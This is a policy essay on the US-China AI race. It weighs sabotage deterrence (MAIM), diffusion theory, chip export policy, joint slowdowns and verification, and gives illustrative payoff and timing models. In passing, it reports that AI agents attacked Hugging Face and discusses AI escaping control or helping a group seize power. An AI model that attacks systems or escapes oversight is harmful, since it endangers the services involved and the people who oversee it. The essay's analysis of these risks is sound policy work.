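The critics' third main complaint is that sabotage rarely stops anything for good. A laboratory whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier version. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulated AI races between the United States and China that he has seen, the two sides often sabotage each other covertly, which slows both but has not halted either. He calls this a limited sample. Mazarr doubts that either country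 could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, ask why the threat would deter anyone. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses essentially as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

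A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *V* be what a state would gain by reaching superintelligence alone, compared with the restraint that MAIM is meant to produce. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops it, and *C* the extra cost of trying, including wasted money and the risk of war. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − *q*)*V* > *C*.

The RAND objection is in effect that *C* is close to zero, in which case any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. If *V* is 100 and sabotage works nine times out of ten, the attempt is worth 10, and only a *C* above 10 will deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in effect that *C* is large, because a state that presses on must protect its project at great expense, face worse attacks and reveal its intentions. They also argue that MAIM is useful even if it only steers a determined rival towards less dangerous methods.

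But *C* grows mainly as the attacks become more severe. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response even if the action succeeds. He expects MAIM to shift from denial to punishment because the prize is so large and sabotage so unreliable, and he considers punishment much more dangerous. A high chance of failure might still deter cautious leaders, even if the calculation favoured trying.

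Both sides of this exchange judge sabotage by whether it would stop the rival, which seems too strict. By the paper's own logic, a state is threatened by a large gap in capabilities. If China is six and a half months behind and sabotage sets American laboratories back by six months, the two are almost level. Delay may therefore be enough for a close follower, but the sabotage would have to be repeated, and each repetition would be another attack on a nuclear power.

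### Mistakes that start the conflict

The RAND commentary's most serious objection is that MAIM could cause the war it is meant to prevent. Since no one could know when a rival's AI had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The commentary also calls the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive.

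Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the last charge that the coercive state is the one trying to dominate everyone, and that sabotaging it is self-defence. They concede that few people now regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but say that norms adapt, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They say mistakes arise from the race itself. Without an agreed escalation ladder, they argue, a state that had lost hope of disrupting its rival or stealing its models might go straight to preventive war, and they give Russia as an example.

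Mazarr rejects the view of the race that this reply assumes. He expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would offer total dominance and no one would have to strike before it. He also reports that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect such a moment. His alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, includes formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI, better intelligence, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and infrastructure that can survive an attack. In a later RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient without disrupting American progress.

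These proposals are close to the opposite of MAIM, which needs data centres to stay vulnerable. Which is safer depends on how suddenly a state could gain an advantage. If Mazarr is right about gradual progress, states lose little by protecting their projects and waiting. If a recursion could produce dominance within a year, protected projects would frighten everyone else, and a rival might attack before the protection was complete.

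### How likely is it?

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates how probable each is if the earlier ones are true. He assumes the United States is the leader and China the saboteur, but notes that the roles could change.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China will then sabotage American AI, delaying it by at least six months (about 60%).
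- The United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplied together, these give about 25%, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But by his own definitions, the second claim already includes the six-month delay, so the chance of that delay is 70% times 60%, or 42%. The 17-point difference is the chance that China's sabotage works and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome the RAND critics fear. On these numbers, that happens in two out of five cases where sabotage succeeds. The definition also leaves out the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues want most, a threat so convincing that nobody has to carry it out.

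The percentages are one analyst's judgement, but the reasons behind them are useful. One reason China might not attack is that it expects to follow closely behind American laboratories, so that no dangerous gap opens. Export controls and limits on distillation are meant to keep China further behind. If they succeed, China loses its peaceful way of avoiding domination, and sabotage becomes more attractive.

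Delaney also considers whether MAIM is desirable by comparing three outcomes. It might end in nuclear war, or it might lead to a joint slowdown, with more time to make AI safe and a future shared with China. China might also do nothing, and the United States might race ahead with less time for safety. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause could accept some risk of escalation to get one, but someone who thinks nuclear war would be worse than almost anything else could not.

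### What short timelines change

How soon AGI arrives is easily confused with how fast AI improves once it can do its own research, but the two affect MAIM differently.

MAIM's threat of sabotage is more credible if AGI comes soon. Frontier AI now depends on large, visible data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting them would take significant time and effort. In ten years companies may be able to spread training over many sites or move it underground. But an early date also leaves less time to agree on red lines, test inspection methods and persuade generals and diplomats that a training run can threaten national survival. A government that expects AGI in 2028 would therefore have the threat of sabotage without most of the safeguards meant to keep the proposal from going wrong.

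Whether MAIM works depends on how fast AI improves. Delaney points out that if progress is very slow, no one gains a decisive advantage and no one needs to attack, while if it is very fast, the rival may find out too late. MAIM fits the range in between, which he puts at months to years. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in that range, but Abecassis thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks.

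Suppose a government needs two months to detect and confirm a recursion, and two more to try the lower rungs of the ladder and wait for an answer. A year-long recursion would leave time for both, but a six-week one would force the government either to strike hard at the first sign or to strike before the recursion starts, on a guess that one is coming. Arnold describes how this could become a spiral in which each side fears that the other will attack if it seems close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to attack first.

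If Beijing expects AGI much later than Washington does, it will not see recursive self-improvement by American AI as an emergency until late, and the threat of Chinese sabotage that is supposed to restrain American companies will hardly exist. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should make China more aware of the dangers of racing to superintelligence. But if Chinese leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and would be decisive, they would have a new reason to sabotage American projects and an equally good reason to speed up their own.

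## The case that the date of AGI should not drive policy

Amodei and Hendrycks would deal with a rival close to AGI in very different ways, but both think the date of its arrival could decide who dominates whom. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks power depends mainly on how widely a country uses a technology, which takes decades to settle. Nvidia's Jensen Huang doubts that the date matters for a different reason, which concerns who supplies the world's chips. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, quotes him asking on CNN in 2025, "Does it really matter who gets there first?" and answering that he didn't think so. If either man is right, six months of Chinese delay is worth much less than assumed in the previous two sections.

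### Power from wide use

Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, which, like electricity, find uses in nearly every industry. He explained its argument in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025). He said that the countries that came out ahead in past industrial revolutions were those that spread these technologies across their whole economies, a process he calls diffusion, and not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions.

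Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) describes cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century Germany excelled in new industries such as chemicals, but the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers and using machine tools throughout its factories. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States gained more from computers because it used them more widely.

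This changes the value of delay in the hypothetical case where an American laboratory reaches AGI six months before a Chinese one. Suppose the American economy then needs 10 years to absorb the technology and China's needs 12. The United States reaches widespread use 30 months before China, and only six of those months come from having AGI first. A control that delays the Chinese laboratory by six months raises the lead to 36 months. Cutting a year from American adoption instead raises it to 42. If China needs only eight years, it reaches widespread use 18 months before the United States, and the same control still leaves China a year ahead.

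Ding thinks the United States is better than China at adopting AI. According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he finds that more American than Chinese training institutions meet a basic standard of quality, and he wants Washington to concentrate on "running fast" instead of restricting China's access to technology. That means training more AI engineers in more places and helping small firms use AI. According to the introduction to a Lawfare interview with him, China does much worse at diffusion than most accounts imply.

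Anthropic, by contrast, fears that China could adopt AI faster. If it is right, Ding's theory makes China a more serious competitor, and a lead in models offers less protection. China's leaders may also share his theory. In April, Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI.

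Ding's theory removes the urgency of chip controls, but someone who accepts his history could still support them as a way to slow Chinese adoption, even if AGI were 30 years off. Putting AI into every factory and office takes a great deal of computing power, because the models have to run all day after companies have trained them. Triolo, who opposes the controls, notes in The Cairo Review that the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that Washington banned for a time in 2025, was useful for this kind of work. Ding himself objects to the controls because he judges that the United States has more to gain from advancing quickly itself.

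### AI as a normal technology

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They mean the phrase as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

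Their prediction rests on the distance between a capable model and a changed economy. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, separates the steps:

- researchers invent a method, such as the large language model;
- companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in;
- early users try it, for example by making simple apps;
- people and organisations adapt their habits and working practices to it.

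A laboratory that announced AGI would have completed only the first step. The later steps depend on customers, managers and regulators, and a better model doesn't necessarily speed them up.

In a 2025 conversation published by the technology company O'Reilly, Narayanan cited OpenAI's figures showing that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used its reasoning models on a given day, although these were its most capable models. He concluded that the real bottleneck is new skills and working habits. But OpenAI could easily remove this particular delay in adoption by choosing the model for users. Hospitals and armies are harder to change. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that radiologists' employment and pay are still rising, though their work once looked easy to automate.

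Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to meet catastrophic risks with resilience, the ability to withstand an attack or accident and recover. According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology* on a public mailing list, they argue that drastic measures based on the fear of uncontrollable superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its harms, such as inequality, will then resemble those of earlier technologies.

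The same reasoning applies to slowing a rival. If Washington provokes Chinese retaliation to gain six months before an AGI that changes little for 20 years, it gains little from those six months. Repairing the software of hospitals and power grids is useful whether AGI comes soon or late. However, a government also has to consider how likely it is that AI isn't a normal technology, and how much harm would come from treating it as one. Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to put probabilities on their view, so their argument supports building resilience better than it supports relying on resilience alone.

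### The AI industry as its own first customer

The hardest case for this view is AI that does AI research. Suppose the Chinese laboratory is six months behind, and the American laboratory's research becomes four times faster when it reaches AGI. Over the next six months, the American laboratory will make 24 months of progress at the old speed. If the Chinese laboratory then reaches AGI and its research speeds up just as much, it will still be six months behind on the calendar, but that gap will now represent 24 months of progress at the old speed. If research keeps accelerating, the difference in capability will keep growing.

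Narayanan told O'Reilly that he and Kapoor did not expect recursive self-improvement, if it happened, to be an exception to the usual pattern. That was before Amodei's 2026 essays, which described AI writing most of the code at major AI companies and speeding up its own development. If Amodei is even roughly right, the AI industry has gone through all of Narayanan's steps in about four years. Recursive self-improvement needs no other industry, so slow adoption in radiology has no bearing on whether a laboratory can use its own models to build better ones.

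Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that even a brilliant model has to be put to use outside the laboratory before it makes a country powerful. That seems right for economic growth and for much of military power. Bauschard points out that, for the AI-driven drones Amodei fears, someone has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished aircraft to the war.

The diffusion argument should not reassure a government much about cyberattack, because a few dozen specialists can use a model to break into existing networks without anyone else in the country learning anything new. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not need specialists. Bauschard's own example of a lead that would matter is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or recover from. The date of such an advantage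 matters because defenders need the time before it arrives to repair their systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory would be seriously weakened if a company automated its research, pulled years ahead and gave its government a military advantage while offices and factories went on much as before. If companies automated their research and none pulled far ahead, that would be evidence against those who expect a breakaway. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are still six or seven months behind, even though American companies have handed a great deal of coding to AI. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor only slightly, because people still direct the research and Chinese laboratories learn a good deal by following American ones.

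### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Huang considers AI important and does not expect its effects to be slow. He told Congress on 1 December that America "must win the global AI competition". By winning he means that the world builds its AI on American technology, which could happen without America reaching AGI first.

Most AI developers write software on top of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that China has several hundred thousand AI developers who would rather stay with Nvidia, but who will start writing software for Huawei's chips if Washington forces them to use those. He therefore wanted to sell China the previous generation of chips and keep the newest at home. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that he defended H20 sales in July 2025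 as a way to limit Huawei's market share.

In his statement of 1 December, printed in The Business Times' *‘I take full responsibility’*, Huang also argues that restrictions can give Huawei a protected home market in which to grow before it expands abroad. He compares this with 5G networks, where he thinks America was wrong to cede leadership to China. He accepts that national security must limit what Nvidia sells, and says America should get the best chips first and in the greatest numbers.

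Sacks also believes that months matter. He told CBS News in September (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused. Woodhouse finds it odd that a man so worried about Chinese AI would help supply it. Sacks's views can be consistent if older chips keep developers loyal without doing much for China's best models, but that is harder to believe of the H200 than of the H20.

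The H200 became the test of the policy. President Trump said in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and the administration required vetted buyers, a 25% tariff and an adequate supply for American customers. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said, "They're rejecting our chips," and was unsure that the approach would work, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

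Nvidia reported in August that Beijing was restricting purchases. By November, about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from that generation in the quarter to late October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports, while Huang was briefly out of his job over the affair.

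Beijing's refusal hurts the policy but supports the theory behind it. A government has little need to keep out a foreign product that its companies don't want. Beijing apparently agreed with Sacks that Chinese companies would choose Nvidia if allowed to, and that Huawei would suffer, so it blocked the chips. Nothing in the American plan could force it to let them in.

Dependence did develop in rented data centres abroad, where Beijing had less control. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these supplied two-fifths of China's AI compute before Washington restricted them in November. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* defends Washington's earlier tolerance of such renting as a sensible trade, because it drew Chinese business away from Chinese chip factories and might have let Washington see some of what Chinese companies were doing. Renting also gives the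 supplier more leverage than selling does, since a chip that China has bought keeps working if relations worsen. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China". But Washington can use this leverage only once or twice before Chinese companies decide that Huawei is the safer supplier, whatever they think of its chips.

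"We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," Amodei wrote in January, in a passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He thinks China will build its own chip industry in any case, but that this will take many years and American chips would give China a big boost in the meantime. The H200 episode supports him on China's determination, but it is weaker evidence of the boost because Beijing turned away so many of the chips.

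Huang's critics also point to his motives. He has described China as a $50 billion market, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him at a hearing on 3 December of spending years raising Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. His financial interest is a good reason not to take his word for how dependent China would become, but it doesn't make the claim false, and Beijing's behaviour is better evidence than his word. In his written statement to the same committee, Huang (2026), *Statement of Jensen Huang*, conceded that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

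Timing is a bigger problem for the argument than his motives. A Chinese laboratory can train models on a new chip as soon as the chip is installed, while the dependence that is supposed to benefit the United States builds up over years. If AGI is 20 years away, Washington might reasonably accept that trade-off. If it arrives in 2028, China will have used the chips and Washington will have had almost no time to use the leverage. So the case for selling depends on the date of AGI about as much as the case for refusing to sell does.

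## The case for slowing down together

Amodei would negotiate with Beijing once the United States has a long lead, and Hendrycks would do it under the threat of sabotage. Some researchers think Washington should go straight to an agreement to slow down, because a race to superintelligence would damage the United States even if it won. They claim that even a government interested only in its own survival should prefer a shared limit to winning the race.

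### How the race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to calls for an American crash programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended such a programme the month before. Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind these calls and argue that anyone who believes them has good reason not to race.

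The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage. For that to happen, military capability would have to jump suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement, and the new system would have to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The second assumption is that governments understand this advantage and act rationally to protect themselves. If China's leaders did not understand it, the United States would have no rival in a race to superintelligence.

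If China's leaders understand the stakes, they will see an American project as a threat to their country's existence and may attack it before it succeeds. A limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using malware, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, might look less dangerous to them than permanent subordination. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons China might not attack and reject them all. China might be unaware of the stakes, but that contradicts the assumption that its leaders understand them. Washington might try to hide the project, but the project would need too much power, construction and staff to stay secret. Beijing might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that American engineers would have no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem either, because China would have more reason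 to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing the research.

If the project escaped attack, its engineers would still have to control what they built. A system that can overwhelm every army could also kill its makers if they lost control of it. A sudden jump in capability makes losing control more likely, because it leaves little time to replace methods that worked on weaker systems. Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk is higher if the racers' own assumptions are true, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is in general.

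If the United States won the race, a few people, perhaps the head of one company or part of the security services, would hold the same advantage over other Americans that the country held over China. A secret and hurried project would leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of whoever ran it, even though supporters of an American victory usually say they are defending democracy.

### When restraint pays

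Many people who accept these dangers still think a race is inevitable because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers turn it into a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to race only if the other does. Each side then needs confidence that the other will hold back, but has no incentive to cheat if the other does.

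Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in stages. They start with the payoffs that someone who favours racing would assign, and revise them as they add arguments. Each number is one state's payoff from an outcome, and they stress that only the order of the numbers matters.

| Outcome for the state | Racers' view | After counting risks | After doubting dominance | With cooperation |
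|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risks in the second column include more than AI escaping control. AI that obeys perfectly could still help a small group seize power or provoke a preventive war. It could gradually take over decisions because people who delegate to it gain a competitive advantage. It could also weaken nuclear deterrence by finding an enemy's submarines and warheads, or by leaving commanders less time to think.

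Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. Much of that research is meant to detect when a model is becoming dangerous, which is useful only if the laboratory can then stop. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives.

The third column reflects doubt that the winner would dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not a rival just behind it. Theft, copying and sabotage tend to keep rivals close. Recursive self-improvement could open a large gap quickly, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state gains no advantage from a system it doesn't control.

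Only the last revision makes restraint the better choice. In the second column, racing is still better whatever the rival does. In the third, a state does equally well either way if its rival holds back, and better by racing if its rival races, so it has no reason to hold back. The last revision raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which reflects the benefits the paper attributes to cooperation and perhaps deterrence. That increase is hard to justify if a workable agreement is out of reach.

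The paper could have derived a trust dilemma on safer grounds, without any assumption about cooperation. Most of the dangers it lists also threaten a state that races alone, although that state can take more care than one with a close rival. Yet the paper leaves the payoff for racing alone at 4 when it accounts for the risks. Lowering that payoff to 2 would produce the dilemma.

In the final column, racing has a higher payoff than holding back only if the rival races too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't conclude that a state certain its rival will race should do the same, partly because human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival. They also think such certainty is unrealistic, since racing makes the rival more likely to race. The payoff of 0 for holding back alone may be too low if Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones as much as ChinaTalk argues.

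### How much trust is enough?

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification could be far from perfect, because both sides would gain so much from restraint. In their illustration each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If *c* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

10*c* > 2*c* + (1 − *c*),

which is true whenever *c* is above one-ninth, or about 11%. The final numbers in the table above require *c* to be above one-third.

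In another, much less encouraging example from their paper, an American government on the verge of superintelligence sees a 10% chance of losing control of it if it goes ahead, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it stops. It regards either outcome as ruin. Katzke and Futerman accept that such a government would go ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would do the same.

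On this reckoning, restraint is better when the rival is less likely to cheat than one's own project is to end in disaster. The risks of war and of a seizure of power at home matter so much to the argument because they raise the chance of disaster. An official who puts that chance at 50% could accept quite weak inspections, while one who puts it at 5% would want near certainty that the rival was complying. Much of the disagreement about whether verification is good enough therefore comes from disagreement about how dangerous an American project would be.

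### If nobody can dominate

Katzke and Futerman address people who expect one state to gain a decisive advantage. They say that if progress were gradual, states that were behind would see the danger early and the gains would spread across borders, so no state would get far enough ahead to have such an advantage. Their argument therefore works better against Aschenbrenner than against Anthropic, whose case doesn't need a decisive advantage. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American policy of keeping a general technological lead over China, which need not include such a race.

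Some of the dangers would remain even if AGI gave no country a decisive advantage. The risk of a Chinese attack would disappear, or soon fade, since few governments would bomb a nuclear power over a lead of some months. But that risk would remain if Beijing mistakenly believed the advantage was decisive. Loss of control would be less catastrophic but still serious. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were nowhere near able to overwhelm an army. Much of the danger of a seizure of power at home would remain, because taking over one's own government is easier than defeating a nuclear-armed state. The points about safety research do not depend on a decisive advantage.

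These arguments apply less clearly to a government that slows its rival and goes carefully itself, as Amodei proposes. The argument about loss of control may even favour slowing the rival. But the argument about trust counts against it, because Chinese officials who see Washington restricting their chips have some reason to conclude that it wants to win and would not keep a bargain. Washington could offer to lift the restrictions in return for an agreement, but having already imposed them, it would have fewer penalties left to threaten if China later broke that agreement.

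### An agreed limit

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes one way to slow down together. It comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built soon would probably cause human extinction. The team wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, which they could do before agreeing that they need to use it. It then wants governments to use the switch for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades. The paper compares the Halt with three other scenarios and rates the risks of each.

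| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: Washington races for control of world AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: private companies compete with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: states hold each other back, as in MAIM | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

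These ratings are one team's judgements, and a reader who thinks AI is easy to control would rate the bottom three rows lower. The rating for war under a Halt depends on governments complying. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote in TIME in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which would risk war if the data centre were Chinese. The team admits that a Halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy.

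American policy in late 2026 doesn't fit any one row. It resembles Light-Touch at home, but the chip controls are meant to keep a lead, as a National Project would be.

Joint limits can stop short of a Halt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a joint decision not to build AGI, but also milder rules that require safety tests and monitoring for dangerous capabilities without capping how capable models may become. The milder rules would be easier to accept but do less to remove the fear that a rival is about to pull ahead.

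### What inspectors could see

An inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without exposing its other secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think the trade-off explains why arms treaties are so rare. Treaties work best for weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian goods and on which the rest of the economy doesn't depend. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nothing else would depend on it until it succeeded.

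Large data centres are the easiest thing to check because they are hard to hide. A state that lets foreign governments watch them by satellite, estimate their power use and track the chips supplied to them reveals little that its rivals couldn't already find out. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into the chips could provide more evidence, so no single method would have to detect every violation.

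It is harder to check what a known data centre is doing. Katzke and Futerman were writing about a separate government project, but American companies now do their most advanced research while selling AI services to the public. The same data centre could serve customers by day and run automated AI research by night. The MIRI team lists monitoring known compute as an open research question. Inspectors could enforce a cap on chips without entering the laboratory, but to enforce a limit on self-improvement they would have to look inside, where a company keeps its most valuable secrets. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have that access in American companies, but Washington and Beijing are much less likely to give it to each other's inspectors.

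Algorithms are even harder to control, because counts of chips and data centres miss them. Arnold raises this objection to MAIM, and it applies to treaties too. With better algorithms, or with training spread across many small sites, a secret project could fit into buildings that no treaty counts. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would make control harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and expect that pushing AI beyond today's frontier will eventually not require large data centres. An agreement that relies on counting them would therefore work for only a limited number of years.

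Inspectors can count chips more easily while a few companies make nearly all of them. Chip controls may shorten that period, because each restriction gives Beijing another reason to build a separate supply chain that outsiders cannot easily follow.

Katzke and Futerman suggest that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of conflict may be enough to enforce an agreement. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties for cheating would have to be very strong and might have to apply to small violations, and they find few concrete proposals beyond economic sanctions. Their view seems more realistic, since Katzke and Futerman's depends on leaders in both capitals sharing the same estimate of the danger for years.

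### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

According to Fudan University, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue on AI, and officials held a first round in Geneva in May 2024. After Trump visited China in May 2026, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

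Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September produced the present arrangement. ChinaTechNews prints the two governments' statements side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and they are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The American text calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is just the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

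The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet.

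Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything that would stifle the technology. Back in Washington he sounded more open to regulation, saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed to some joint guardrails, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

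The only specific guardrail Bessent described was an agreement between the two leaders that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks includes this promise. By late November, neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

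As of early December 2026, neither government has publicly accepted any limit on how fast it or its companies develop AI. The September agreement commits them to talks. The understanding on military AI concerns how armies may use AI, and Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition. He said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead" and called frontier American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

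Better inspections alone would probably not change this. Trump still says that "whoever wins SI wins", which puts him in the first column of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, where racing alone is better than mutual restraint. Someone with those payoffs would want to race even if he could verify everything China did. Katzke and Futerman themselves call political will a bigger obstacle than technique. Xi's language is more cooperative. He said at the White House in September that the two countries should not guard against each other in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. But the country that is behind risks little by saying this, and he has not publicly offered to slow Chinese development.

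The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described is the closest thing yet to a first step towards a verified limit, because two governments can't cap a dangerous capability until they measure it in the same way. Washington is still trying to slow China's AI development, though, and its new rule on rented computing power took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

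## How the expected date changes the value of slowing a rival

The American rule on rented computing power that took effect on 19 November will help Washington only if AGI arrives after the rule has slowed Chinese laboratories and before they have replaced the computing power they lost. Every slowing measure has a similar period in which it works. A short calculation shows how much a measure's value depends on whether AGI arrives within that period. The model is an illustration made for this report, and its numbers are invented.

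### A measure with a beginning and an end

Suppose a slowing measure takes *L* years to start working. (Here *L* is a lag, not the lead it stood for earlier.) From then on it cuts the rival's pace by a fraction *f*. It stops working in year *H*, when the rival has built substitutes. If the first AGI arrives in year *T*, the measure has by then denied the rival

*f* × max(0, min(*T*, *H*) − *L*)

years of progress, counted at the rival's normal pace. The part after *f* is the number of years the measure has been working. The clock stops at AGI or at the rival's substitutes, whichever comes first, and the result can't fall below zero.

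Suppose a measure like a ban on chip sales takes one year to start working (*L* = 1), then halves the rival's pace (*f* = 0.5) until year six (*H* = 6). If AGI arrives in one year, the rival has lost no progress. If AGI arrives in three years, the rival has spent two of them at half pace and lost one year of progress. If AGI arrives in ten years, the rival has spent five of them at half pace and lost 2.5 years of progress. A ban on chipmaking machines would start working later and last longer, so the table uses *L* = 4 and *H* = 12 for it, with the same *f*.

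| AGI arrives in | Progress denied by a chip ban | Progress denied by a machine ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 years | 0 years |
| 3 years | 1 year | 0 years |
| 6 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 10 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |

The chip ban's 2.5 years in the last row is generous, because it assumes that the rival returns to its old pace once it has substitutes. A country that is behind may go faster, because it can copy others' work. If it regains half a year of lost progress every year after year six, only half a year of the ban's effect is left in year ten, and nothing in year 11. In that case, the ban achieves the most if AGI arrives around year six and little if it arrives next year or in the 2040s.

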